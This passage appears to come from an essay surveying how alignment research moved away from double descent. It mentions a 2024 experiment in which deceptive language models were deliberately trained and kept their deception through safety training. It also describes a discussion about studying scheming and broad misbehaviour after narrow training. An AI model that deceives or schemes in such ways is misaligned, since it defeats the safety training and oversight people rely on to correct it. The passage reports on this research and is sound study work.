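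### What later arguments rest on

Attention to double descent has been uneven. Jeffares and van der Schaar counted 149 papers at NeurIPS 2024 that mentioned double descent, grokking or lottery tickets. On the AI Alignment Forum, however, the page for posts on double descent is still a stub, last edited in February 2024. Its newest entries are Hobbhahn's post and a summary of the Anthropic paper, both from January 2023. This is only a rough sign of fading interest, because forum users don't tag posts consistently and people kept linking to Hubinger's 2019 posts.

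The recent argument about misalignment in *You Are What You Eat* rests on other work. The paper cites singular learning theory and research on underspecification, in which networks that score alike in testing behave differently elsewhere. It also points out that a little further training can undo the safety training of language models. It cites Hubinger's work, but not his posts on double descent. The references include his post on minimal circuits, the 2019 paper on inner optimizers, and a 2024 experiment in which he and colleagues deliberately trained deceptive language models and found that the deception survived safety training. That experiment shows that a deceptive model can persist once it exists, but it does not test whether ordinary training would create one.

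Some researchers now avoid vocabulary from the 2019 debate, such as "inductive bias". In a LessWrong discussion about steering how language models generalize, one participant asked whether a property like scheming can be called an inductive bias, since the term usually refers to something much lower-level. The researcher proposing the work agreed and said this was why they tried not to use the term. They wanted to study the tendencies of trained models directly: whether developers can make good behaviour hard to dislodge, whether a model's existing dispositions make some policies easier to learn, and why training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes a model misbehave more widely. They mentioned grokking as a possible source of toy models for the last question, but double descent did not come up in the exchange.
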